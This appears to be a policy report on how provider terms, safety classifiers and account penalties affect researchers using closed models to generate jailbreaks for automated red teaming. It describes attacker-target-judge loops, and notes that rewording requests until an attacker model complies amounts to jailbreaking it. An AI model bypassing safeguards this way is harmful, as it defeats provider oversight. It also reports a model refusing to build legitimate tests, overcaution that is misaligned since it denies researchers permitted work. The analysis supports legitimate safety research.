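# Provider rules and research access for using closed AI models to write jailbreaks

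## How one model is used to attack another

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, in good faith, to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from the military and computer security, and AI researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A traditional red team has permission from the organization it attacks, but AI researchers use the term more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applied it to outsiders who test a released system with or without its maker's explicit consent.

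Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *HarmBench*, a standard test for attacks and defenses, that manual testing cannot cover the range of inputs a deployed model might meet. Researchers and AI companies therefore use a second model to write the jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote the prompts for the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under test. OpenAI has its own attacker for this work, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), while a university group has to rent or download one.

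### Three roles and a loop

Automated red teaming has three roles. The attacker model generates an input that might draw out unwanted behavior, the target model responds, and the judge model evaluates whether the attempt succeeded. In most designs, the result then goes back to the attacker, which generates a new input, and the cycle repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

Designs differ in how strictly they separate the attacker, target and judge. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) never showed the attacker the target's replies, and they had three judge models decide on each answer by majority vote. They wanted to avoid a model grading its own work, and they thought feedback could inflate the success rate. They did not test whether this separation gave better results than one strong model with careful instructions.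 In OpenAI's harder test of Astra, by contrast, the attackers respond to the target's answers and change strategy over several turns, as a real adversary would.

Mazeika and colleagues put the basic score in a formula. Let *y* be a behavior the target should not show, *g* a method that produces *N* test inputs *x₁ … x_N* aimed at it, and *f* the target, whose answer to an input, cut off after *T* tokens (fragments of words), is *f_T(x)*. The judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is then the share of inputs that worked:

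$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Mazeika and colleagues found that a different *T* in the formula could change the rate by up to 30% under an older scoring method, which looked for set phrases in the answer.

The judge can also make mistakes. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku was both attacker and judge, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade 178 of the attempts again. The two judges agreed 89.3% of the time on a three-way verdict of success, partial success or failure. GPT-5.4 found harm in 11 attempts that Haiku had marked as failures, and no harm in 3 where Haiku had found some. This somewhat eases the worry that a model favors its own attacks when judging them.

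A weak attacker can also distort the measurement. According to *AMT-X* (2026), when filters suppress the attacker's writing, the target can look robust even if it isn't. The choice of attacker therefore affects whether the result is valid, not only how convenient the test is.

### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model is available only through its maker's service, under its maker's terms. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines it by what the user can observe, which is the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The hidden procedure in between may involve one or more models, with further steps before and after. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's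 R1 as examples. People often call such models open source, but a fully open release would also include the training data and code.

For red teaming, closed and open-weight models differ in how much control the provider keeps. Every request to a closed model passes through a service its provider controls, so the provider can monitor or block requests, patch the model or withdraw it. Once open weights are downloaded, the developer has no central point from which to observe use and cannot take the model back, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). An open-weight model may still come with a license and refuse some requests as released, but a researcher can retrain it to remove the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable their safeguards.

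Researchers still cannot ignore closed models, because those are often the ones they want to test. Longpre and colleagues reported that red teamers prefer deployed systems with millions of users, where a flaw has immediate consequences, although rigorous study requires deeper access than companies usually give. The attacking model is a separate choice, so a group can use an open-weight model to attack a closed one, or the reverse.

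### Four things that can stop a closed attacker

A researcher who wants to use a closed model as the attacker may face four different obstacles. People who complain that "the provider won't allow it" often mean any of them.

The plainest constraint is the contract. A provider's usage policy lists forbidden and restricted uses, and its terms of service make that policy binding. As Longpre and colleagues explained, a breach of the policy is a breach of the terms, and the company can respond by closing the account or going to court. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking the company's own products without prior authorization, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing".

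Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak can look like one. Dheekonda, a researcher working on an AI agent that runs red-teaming tests, told Help Net Security in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the model steering the agent sometimes refused to build legitimate tests because it took the operator's aim to be harmful. Highly aligned frontier models also declined to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. So the team's study of one of Meta's Llama models used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. The team gave the refusals as its reason and did not mention any provider's terms.

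Real-time safeguards are separate classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the traffic and block a request or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes classifiers that check every request to the company's Fable 5 and 5.1 models. Requests go to a less capable Opus model if they involve offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, attempts to copy the model, or a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Customers who use the programming interface (API), as a research group would, don't get this switch automatically, and the request stops unless they have set one up.

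Writing jailbreaks is not on that list. A group could still trigger the classifiers by accident, since some of its test behaviors will involve malware or pathogens. The classifiers also check the model's entire input, including material the user did not type. An attacker model that receives the target's answers may therefore trigger them just when an attack works and the target produces something dangerous.

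Providers can also penalize users' accounts afterward. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a user it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the user's access. OpenAI can move an account to stricter settings, cut it off from certain capabilities, or ban it. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's page for developers, an entire organization can lose access after repeated violations, so one student's experiments could cut off a whole laboratory that shares an account.

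Strictly speaking, the only rules are the contract, which sets out what a person may do, and the penalties for breaching it. Refusals and classifiers are technical controls, and they can block permitted requests or let forbidden ones through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin, and its usage policy states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The opposite error is harder to notice. A model may write the jailbreak even though the contract forbids the request, and a researcher who takes this as permission may lose their account.

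Each obstacle also needs its own remedy:

| Obstacle | Where it acts | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | On the user, before any request | An exemption: written permission for a use the policy forbids |
| Trained refusal | In the model, as it answers | Another model, or a version with different training |
| Real-time safeguard | On the request or the answer, in transit | Adjusted safeguards for approved users |
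| Account penalty | On the account, afterward | An appeal, or a promise in advance not to suspend researchers |

Lifting one restriction can leave the others in place. A written exemption from the provider's terms does not change how the model behaves, and the terms still apply if the provider loosens a classifier.

Longpre and colleagues complained that a researcher who gets no answer from a closed system often cannot tell whether a filter caught the input, the model declined, or the interface cut off the reply. When researchers write that they used an open-weight attacker because closed models "refused", they may not know which of these happened.

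### An example: 4,000 requests

A university group measuring how well a model resists jailbreaks might test 200 behaviors that the model should not carry out, with up to 20 attempts at each. If it uses every attempt, the attacker model receives 4,000 requests, the target model answers 4,000 inputs, and the judge grades 4,000 answers, for a total of 12,000 calls. The total is lower if the group stops working on a behavior once an attempt succeeds.

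HarmBench has 510 behaviors, of which 200 are "standard", meaning self-contained requests with no accompanying document or image. Mazeika and colleagues began their list by combining the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and then wrote behaviors that would break laws or widely held norms. Researchers who use such a list are therefore asking about things the providers forbid.

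A single attempt per behavior measures very little. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of 200 behaviors, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. About 200 of the 4,000 attempts would succeed, an attack success rate of 5%. But the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the attacker would succeed at least once on about 128 of the 200 behaviors. Real attempts are not independent, especially when the attacker learns from its failures, but the two rates still differ, and the second better describes what a patient adversary can do. OpenAI scores Astra in a similar way. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

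The volume of requests also makes the group conspicuous. The provider sees one account asking thousands of times for text that could defeat a model's safeguards, and requests from someone with bad intentions would look much the same.

How the rules apply to those 4,000 requests depends on the target and what happens to the outputs. Four variants cover the main cases.

- (a) The target is a model from the attacker's own maker, as when a Claude model attacks another Claude model. One company's terms govern both ends, and the same company could grant permission for both.
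- (b) The target is another company's closed model. Two sets of terms apply, and the attacker's maker has no power to authorize an attack on a competitor's system.
- (c) The target is an open-weight model on the group's own machines. No provider sits at the receiving end, and an attack disturbs nobody's service. The attacker's maker still sees all 4,000 requests.
- (d) The group keeps the outputs, whatever the target, and uses them to train an open-weight attacker of its own. This raises a question unrelated to jailbreaks, because both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the training of other models on what theirs produce.

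Terms like variant (d) already affect which models researchers choose. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the researchers tried three models for writing the checklists a judge would use to grade attacks. They found the three about equally good and chose Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because its license suited commercial use.

That choice was between helper models of similar quality and was based on their licenses. Kimi was chosen as the attacker because other models refused. Neither case shows whether providers' rules move researchers from closed attackers to open-weight ones, a shift this report calls displacement, or whether researchers would have made the same choice for other reasons. If the rules do cause displacement, it is also unclear whether access programs, which give selected researchers credits, adjusted safeguards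 or permission to test, could make a closed model a workable attacker again for a group with 4,000 requests to send.

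## What the providers' terms forbid

A usage policy can restrict what people do to a provider's model and what they do with it. Someone who jailbreaks Claude is doing something to it, but a researcher who has Claude write a jailbreak for a different model is using it as a tool, which many clauses about jailbreaking do not plainly cover. The terms may or may not forbid this, depending on whether a clause refers to "our" safeguards or to anyone's, and on whether it protects a "service" or a model.

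Even people who study these documents find them hard to interpret. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, which often included breaching safeguards, but Anthropic's terms were much more detailed than Google's or DeepSeek's. Google had spread its rules over several documents, making it difficult to tell which applied to which product. Davidson and colleagues think researchers have to guess what the terms leave unclear and assume that the company would agree with them. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since issued new versions. How any of these clauses applies to an attacker model is not settled law, and a provider may interpret its own terms more strictly than a researcher would.

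### When attacker and target share a maker

All the major providers forbid variant (a), such as using Claude to attack Claude, without permission, and most also forbid failed attempts. Anthropic prohibits intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products without prior authorization, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Giving the instruction seems to be enough under that wording, so if 200 of a group's 4,000 attempts succeed, the other 3,800 probably break the rule too.

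OpenAI prohibits "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" separately, so an unsolicited test that never gets past a safeguard can still break the rules. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection", except within its own safety and bug testing programs. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI and the maker of the Grok chatbot, lists the same three activities in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). It allows people to circumvent its safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or have "official written consent".

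The French company Mistral has the least flexible wording. Its commercial terms prohibit bypassing "security or moderation mechanisms" and any "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products, as quoted in *Use Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas summarizes this as a ban on unauthorized testing, but the clause it quotes contains no exception for authorized testing.

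OpenAI's policy also lets users employ its models for "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking", within certain boundaries. The safer interpretation is that a group may benchmark a GPT model's coding or translation but needs an invitation to measure how well it resists jailbreaks, as HarmBench does. The permission comes at the end of a section on training other models, where it clarifies that the training restrictions don't prevent evaluation. It doesn't mention safety testing, which OpenAI prohibits by name elsewhere in the document, and a specific ban normally prevails over a general permission. An xAI customer agreement was stricter and barred customers from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services.

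Reaching the model another way doesn't help much. Anthropic's policy also covers customers who use Claude through cloud companies and authorized resellers. It prohibits creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or to send similar inputs that break the policy, so a laboratory could make its position worse by dividing the 4,000 requests among its students. OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, and a university gateway shared by several laboratories might need that approval.

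Most of these companies can grant permission, but their policies give academic researchers little guidance on getting it. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners" after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. The policy's only example is work in national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Anthropic requires "prior authorization" for jailbreaking without explaining how to request it, although it describes programs for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

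Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) looks more permissive because Google "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A study of jailbreaks would seem to qualify as scientific, but Google decides whether to grant an exception, and the policy doesn't provide a way to ask in advance. A researcher could cite the exception in an appeal, but planning a project around it would be risky.

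### When the target belongs to another company

In variant (b), the group needs permission from the target's maker in any case. The open question is whether the attacker's maker also prohibits the project. If it does, permission from the target's maker won't be enough.

Anthropic's terms appear to forbid using Claude to jailbreak another provider's model. Users may not "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A Claude-written jailbreak that got past a GPT model's safeguards would circumvent OpenAI's guardrails and break its terms. Unlike Anthropic's clause on its own products, this one has no exception for authorized work.

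The clause about other platforms' guardrails can arguably be read less strictly. It belongs to a section on "Fraudulent, Abusive, or Predatory Practices", alongside clauses on subliminal manipulation and plagiarism, so it may well be meant for people who use Claude to cheat other services rather than for good-faith researchers. Anthropic also allows security testing when the system's owner has authorized it or when the work falls within a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. But that permission begins with the words "This section", and the section covers computer and network systems, so on a strict reading it doesn't extend to the guardrails clause. A group that OpenAI had invited to test a GPT model could then breach Anthropic's policy by using Claude to write the attacks. Anthropic probably doesn't want that result, but a careful group would get Anthropic's agreement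 in writing.

Google's policy has the same effect more directly. It prohibits compromising "the security of others' or Google's services", and its examples include generating content that facilitates the circumvention of safety filters, which covers a jailbreak aimed at Claude. Here, at least, the scientific exception could apply.

OpenAI's wording is the most ambiguous. The ban on circumventing "our safeguards" covers only OpenAI's own, but "unsolicited safety testing" could refer to tests of OpenAI's systems or of anyone's. The wording gives some support to the broader reading. The list covers things people "cannot use our services for", which could include using OpenAI's services to test another company's systems. OpenAI also wrote "our" before "safeguards" but not before "safety testing".

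The narrow interpretation, under which the ban protects only OpenAI's systems, makes better sense of the list. Another item already prohibits the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", so a second ban on probing other people's systems would add little. The broad interpretation would also, oddly, put a consumer group in breach if it used ChatGPT to plan unsolicited tests of child car seats. But OpenAI does not define the phrase, and a researcher who relies on the narrow interpretation risks being wrong. The disagreement matters much less when the target's maker has invited the test, because the ban covers only unsolicited tests.

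SpaceXSI's policy is the least restrictive on this variant. SpaceXSI bans jailbreaking as one example of harming its own service, and it tells users to respect "our guardrails". The policy also has general bans on hacking and on harmful or abusive activity, but no clause mentions another company's safeguards.

Mistral's usage policy is broader. According to ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition*, the 2026 text bars customers from using Mistral's products to compromise the security of Mistral "or any other third party". It also prohibits trying to circumvent "security protections and AI safety filters", without specifying whose. ConductAtlas notes that the policy has no exception for authorized security research.

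### When the target runs on the group's own machines

In variant (c), the target is an open-weight model, so the group needs to consider only the terms of the attacker model's maker and the license of the downloaded target.

With Claude as the attacker, it is unclear whether the downloaded model counts as one of the "other platforms or services" whose guardrails users must leave alone. A platform or service usually means something that one party operates for others, and a set of weights on a laboratory's server is closer to software. Anthropic's permission for security testing on "systems you own or operate" also suggests that ownership matters to the company, even if it doesn't formally govern this clause.

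The clause probably doesn't cover a model that the group runs for itself, but only Anthropic could confirm that. It could be read to cover one, because a downloaded model's trained refusals are guardrails in any normal sense and its license may include terms of use. Anthropic may also care less about where the target runs than about the jailbreaks themselves, since one written for an open-weight model sometimes works on a hosted one.

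Using a GPT model as the attacker raises fewer problems. Under the narrow interpretation, OpenAI's ban doesn't apply, because the group isn't testing an OpenAI system. Under the broad one, the group can argue that it operates the target model and requested the test itself, though the argument is weakened because the model's developer, such as Meta, didn't request it.

Google's ban concerns "others' or Google's services", which do not include a model on the group's own hardware. The ban could still apply if the group publishes its successful jailbreaks and some of them also work on a commercial chatbot, because the group would then arguably have distributed content that helps people circumvent a service's filters. SpaceXSI's terms have no relevant clause. Taken literally, Mistral's sentence about "AI safety filters" would cover the filters of a model that the group runs for itself.

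The attacker model has safeguards too. If Claude declines to write a jailbreak for a downloaded Llama model and the researcher disguises the request until Claude complies, the researcher has circumvented Claude's safeguards. Anthropic prohibits this whatever the target is, and OpenAI's policy prohibits the same with GPT models. Truthfully explaining the research is different because it gives the model accurate information about the request. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. A group that automates thousands of requests has an incentive to keep whichever wording produces the fewest refusals, and after enough rounds it may have jailbroken its own attacker model unintentionally.

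The providers also prohibit malware, weapons development and many other things that appear on lists of test behaviors. An attacker model that writes a question intended to elicit malware has not itself written malware, so these bans apply mainly to the target's answers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all report sexual material involving children to outside authorities, and none of their policies has a research exception for it. A group using a closed attacker would be wise to leave that subject out.

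### When the group trains a model on the results

In variant (d), the group trains its own open-weight attacker on the jailbreaks, perhaps so that it will not need the closed model again.

Anthropic prohibits using outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorization, whether or not the new model would compete with Claude. Google's general terms are as broad, prohibiting the use of generated content "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology". Both bans also cover training a model on generated jailbreaks to make it resist them, which is a common reason to collect jailbreaks.

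Google's position is less clear for researchers who use the API. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) contained a narrower ban, on developing "models that compete with the Services". Google's service-specific terms override its general terms when the two conflict. An API customer could therefore train a specialized attacker model that competes with nothing Google sells if the narrow ban conflicts with the broad one, but not if both bans apply together.

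OpenAI restricts fewer kinds of models, only those "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services", but more activities. Customers may not use OpenAI models to create training data, tasks or rubrics for such models, to supply labels, scores or rewards, or to select and filter examples. The ban applies even if someone else trains the resulting model, and even if the outputs come from an evaluation run for another purpose. OpenAI's reason is that training on its outputs can pass on capabilities without the safeguards that go with them.

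In automated red teaming, these terms affect the judge as much as the attacker. If a GPT model grades 4,000 attempts and the grades then serve as rewards for training an open-weight attacker, the group has used the GPT model to provide "feedback used in training". OpenAI's terms now explicitly list rubrics, such as the checklists that Qwen3-235B wrote in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*.

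Whether these terms apply depends on whether a model that writes jailbreaks is a substitute for an OpenAI model. It cannot hold a general conversation or write a customer's software, so it hardly competes with ChatGPT, but it does replace a GPT model for the group's one task. The word "intended" may help the group, since few researchers build an attacker to take OpenAI's customers. A defensive project may have a weaker case, because an open-weight chatbot trained to resist jailbreaks is a plausible alternative to OpenAI's.

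SpaceXSI prohibits using outputs to develop "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI". The words "that compete with SpaceXSI" may apply to the whole phrase or only to the products and services. On the second reading, the ban covers every machine learning model. SpaceXSI also prohibits distilling outputs, which usually means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Mistral's terms are the least restrictive of the five providers'. According to ConductAtlas' *Output Restrictions*, Mistral's commercial terms prohibit training competing models on its image outputs, and a separate clause prohibits using outputs to reverse engineer its products. Neither would obviously stop a group from training an attacker model on text outputs.

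### The variants compared

The assessments of the four variants below are based only on the terms of the attacker model's maker. In variant (b), the target model's maker would also have to agree.

| Attacker's maker | (a) Target from the same maker | (b) Target from another company | (c) Open-weight target on own machines | (d) Training an attacker on the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden without an approved exception | Unclear; depends on whose systems "unsolicited safety testing" covers | Unclear, probably allowed | Unclear; forbidden if the new model counts as a substitute |
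| Anthropic | Forbidden without prior authorization | Forbidden on the plain wording | Unclear, probably allowed | Forbidden without prior authorization |
| Google | Forbidden outside its testing programs | Forbidden, subject to a possible scientific exception | Unclear, probably allowed | Forbidden under the general terms; unclear for API customers |
| SpaceXSI | Forbidden without red-team status or written consent | Unclear, probably allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if the new model competes; otherwise unclear |
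| Mistral | Forbidden, with no stated exception | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Unclear; the training ban covers images |

The column for variant (c) matters most to a group that studies attack methods and doesn't need to test a commercial product. Such a group can probably use a closed attacker without breaching the provider's contract, as long as the attacker doesn't refuse and nobody trains on the results. A group that wants to measure a commercial model has to deal with the target's terms whichever attacker it uses, so choosing an open-weight attacker removes only one of its two contracts.

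### What an open-weight license adds

Anyone who downloads an attacker model is still bound by the license on its weights. Mistral offers both hosted and downloadable models, and its rules depend on how a customer obtains them. Mistral's *Usage Policy* effective November 28, 2025 applied to products on the company's own platform. It excluded Mistral's open-source models and models running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. However, Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* prohibit partners' customers from bypassing security or moderation mechanisms.

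Mistral AI releases some of its downloadable models under a research license that limits the models, anything derived from them and their outputs to research. This restriction depends on the user's purpose, not on jailbreaking as such. A university group writing jailbreaks for a paper should comply, while a company that sells red teaming to clients might not. Because the limit covers outputs, it also applies to the jailbreaks in any dataset the group publishes.

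Licenses differ between open-weight models, so a group can't tell what it may do just from the fact that a model is open-weight. Unlike with a hosted model, though, the group can read a single license before it starts and keep the copy of the model it downloaded.

### How the wording changed

Explicit bans on jailbreaking are fairly recent and came after restrictions on training. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited using "prompts and results to train an AI model" but did not mention jailbreaking. By June 2024, Anthropic had banned jailbreaking its products "without an authorized use-case approved by Anthropic". That version had no clause about other platforms' guardrails, so a researcher who used Claude to attack another company's model in 2024 had to consider only a more general ban on violating the security of computer systems and software.

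Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on computer and network compromise, effective that September, and said the company still supported searching for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. Anthropic also added its ban on circumventing other platforms' guardrails some time after June 2024. Its policy has therefore become stricter about using Claude against other companies' models and more explicit about permitting conventional security work.

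The other companies also tightened their terms. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited users from circumventing safeguards unless they were on an official red team or had the company's "official blessing". The August 2026 version required written consent instead and added the bans on jailbreaking and on developing competing models. Mistral's policy had no clause about safety filters in November 2025, but one was in force by mid-2026. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* records it in a version dated June 11.

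An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited attempts "to override or circumvent safety filters". The December 2024 rewrite added possible exceptions, which Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* said covered certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses. Google also said the rewrite introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. If so, the academic exception described an existing practice.

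OpenAI's change matters most for academic red teaming because it removed an exception that researchers could use without asking. The January 2024 policy, in a copy published by WiredWhite, required users to respect the company's safeguards. It exempted people with OpenAI's support, such as the experts in its Red Teaming Network, and anyone whose circumvention related to research that followed the company's sharing and publication policy.

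In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI encouraged outsiders to evaluate its models and find their weaknesses. It listed misuse among the research directions it considered especially important, and asked which "red teaming" approaches might help. It asked researchers to report safety and security problems immediately, and reserved the right to act to protect users when a publication concerned security or misuse. A university group that met these conditions could plausibly have run variant (a), with one GPT model attacking another, and needed no individual approval.

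The OpenAI usage policy that took effect on October 29, 2025 had neither exception. It listed "circumventing our safeguards" without qualification, next to the new phrase "unsolicited safety testing". The exceptions most likely disappeared in that rewrite, because OpenAI's changelog describes the only revision in between, in January 2025, as clarifying prohibitions under applicable laws. The changelog entry for October 2025 mentions a single set of policies across all products and does not refer to research. OpenAI's *Business terms* made the sharing and publication policy part of the customer's contract, but the usage policy no longer has an exception that depends on it.

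The latest revision, effective November 20, 2026, left both phrases unchanged and added a section on training other models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new wording as a clarification of existing restrictions. It also confirms that express permissions in existing agreements still apply, so groups that have already negotiated an exemption keep it.

A group that chose an open-weight attacker in 2024 may have worried about refusals, cost or its account, but OpenAI's policy did not yet mention "unsolicited safety testing" and still included a research exception. So if OpenAI's contract has pushed researchers toward open-weight attackers, the effect should appear mainly in work that began after October 2025.

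## How providers monitor and penalize red-teaming traffic

A contractual ban has no consequences for a research group until the provider notices a breach and acts on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both check traffic automatically and respond with escalating penalties, from blocking a single request to closing the account. Without special permission, a group measuring jailbreaks faces the same penalties as a person trying to cause harm.

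### When a classifier blocks a request

If one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request sent through the API, the group receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a code for the policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five codes: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and "general harms", which covers the rest of the usage policy. No code is specific to writing jailbreaks, but a request for a jailbreak could count as a general harm, or as biology if the test behavior involves a pathogen.

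The codes partly solve the problem Longpre and colleagues described, that researchers can't tell what stopped them. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals can carry the same stop signal, but the code identifies the classifier. Some refusals have no code, so researchers still can't be sure what caused them. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores the code with each blocked result.

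Requests to a judge model could accidentally fall under the category for extracting reasoning. Researchers often ask a judge to write out its reasoning before grading, and Anthropic names a "reasoning" field in structured output as a common trigger. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for these requests, so the group would have to reword its instructions to the judge.

Anthropic also charges for refusals in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, even if the model produced no output. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose categories where it measures few false positives. Blocks for cybersecurity and general harms are free if they come before any output, but they still count toward the account's rate limit.

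A group can arrange for a second Claude model to take over when the first is blocked. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. A group that believes it is using Fable 5 as its attacker might then get most of its messages from the weaker Opus 4.8. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so the group can check which model it used if it saved that field.

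A provider may also treat two accounts differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the things the company uses to refine its safeguards. Anthropic does not list the signals. If they include past flags, a laboratory that has run jailbreak tests for months could have more requests blocked than a newcomer repeating its experiment, and the two might report different results for the same attacker.

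OpenAI's checks are harder to observe from outside. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs further checks, then either send the answer or stop the request. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean they broke the rules. Anthropic says much the same about its blocks.

### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

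Penalties usually depend on a pattern of requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that warnings to API customers are linked to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account".

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, at present mainly for biology and chemistry. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. The procedure for cybersecurity is similar. OpenAI says in *Cybersecurity checks* that it temporarily revokes access above certain thresholds, and that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research because it is still calibrating the system.

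Automated experiments can finish before anyone reads a warning email. At 20 requests a minute, an attacker model would send 4,000 requests in 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the group could run the whole experiment overnight and find the warning in the morning, too late to change course. A group running a project for several weeks would have time to respond, but would also be more likely to pass the seven-day deadline.

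A laboratory that shares an account can attach a hashed identifier to each person's requests so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organization. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends the same practice for locating violations more precisely. However, OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

People review some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes how trained staff review flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. A reviewer who saw the same 200 behaviors, each tried 20 times, might well recognize a benchmark, but API traffic need not include anything about who is asking or why.

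According to OpenAI's help page on account warnings, the company may issue a warning for attempts to bypass its safeguards and may close an account for circumventing security controls. When it bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A student who uses a personal account for red-teaming could therefore lose their other OpenAI accounts too.

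Both companies accept appeals, but the process is designed to correct mistakes. OpenAI asks users to explain why they think the warning or closure was wrong. Red teamers whose test fell within the rules can do that. But a group that ran variant (a), using a GPT model to attack another GPT model without permission, violated the policy even if its intentions were good, so it can only ask for leniency.

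### What 4,000 requests do to a violation rate

Anthropic does not exempt jailbreaking researchers from being flagged when they take part in its program that gives scientists free API credits. In the program's FAQ, Anthropic says that such work plays a crucial role in AI safety, but that it acts "whenever an organization's prompt activity hits our violation rate thresholds".

This is consistent with Anthropic's assurance that a block does not "by itself" indicate a violation, because the assurance covers a single block and the thresholds apply to an organization's overall activity. Anthropic does not say whether blocks count toward the violation rate or whether it calculates the rate separately with stricter criteria. If blocks do count, the wide safety margin on its classifiers would inflate the rate of anyone working near a sensitive subject.

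A rate is a bad measure for a red-teaming account, because almost everything the account sends is suspicious. Consider three accounts, with invented numbers:

| Account | Requests | Flagged | Flagged share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red-teaming group with its own account | 4,000 | 3,800 | 95% |
| Same group on a laboratory's shared account | 40,000 | 3,800 | 9.5% |
| Abuser who also does ordinary work | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |

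The abuser has the lowest share of flagged requests and the research group has the highest, even though some of the abuser's 250 flagged requests may be part of a real crime and the research group may never use any of the text for harm. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether 95%, 9.5% or 5% would trigger a warning. The companies may also weigh the number of flagged requests, their severity or how quickly they arrive, and any of these could change the order of the three accounts.

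A share near 95% is plausible for some test sets. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluators' attempts to test that model in June 2026. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw Fable 5 hand over to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Those were ordinary test questions, so requests chosen for being harmful would presumably be refused at least as often in the same fields. In other fields, such as fraud or harassment, the share could be much lower.

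Also using Claude as the judge adds another 4,000 calls. If the classifiers flag these too, the share of flagged calls stays high and the number of flags doubles.

Using a separate account for red-teaming raises the share of its traffic that looks suspicious, but a suspension would not stop colleagues' unrelated work. On a shared account, ordinary traffic lowers that share, but a suspension would affect everyone. A group that wants the provider to understand its work probably does better with a separate account and an explanation sent beforehand, although neither company promises that an explanation will change the outcome.

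### Bans and appeals in numbers

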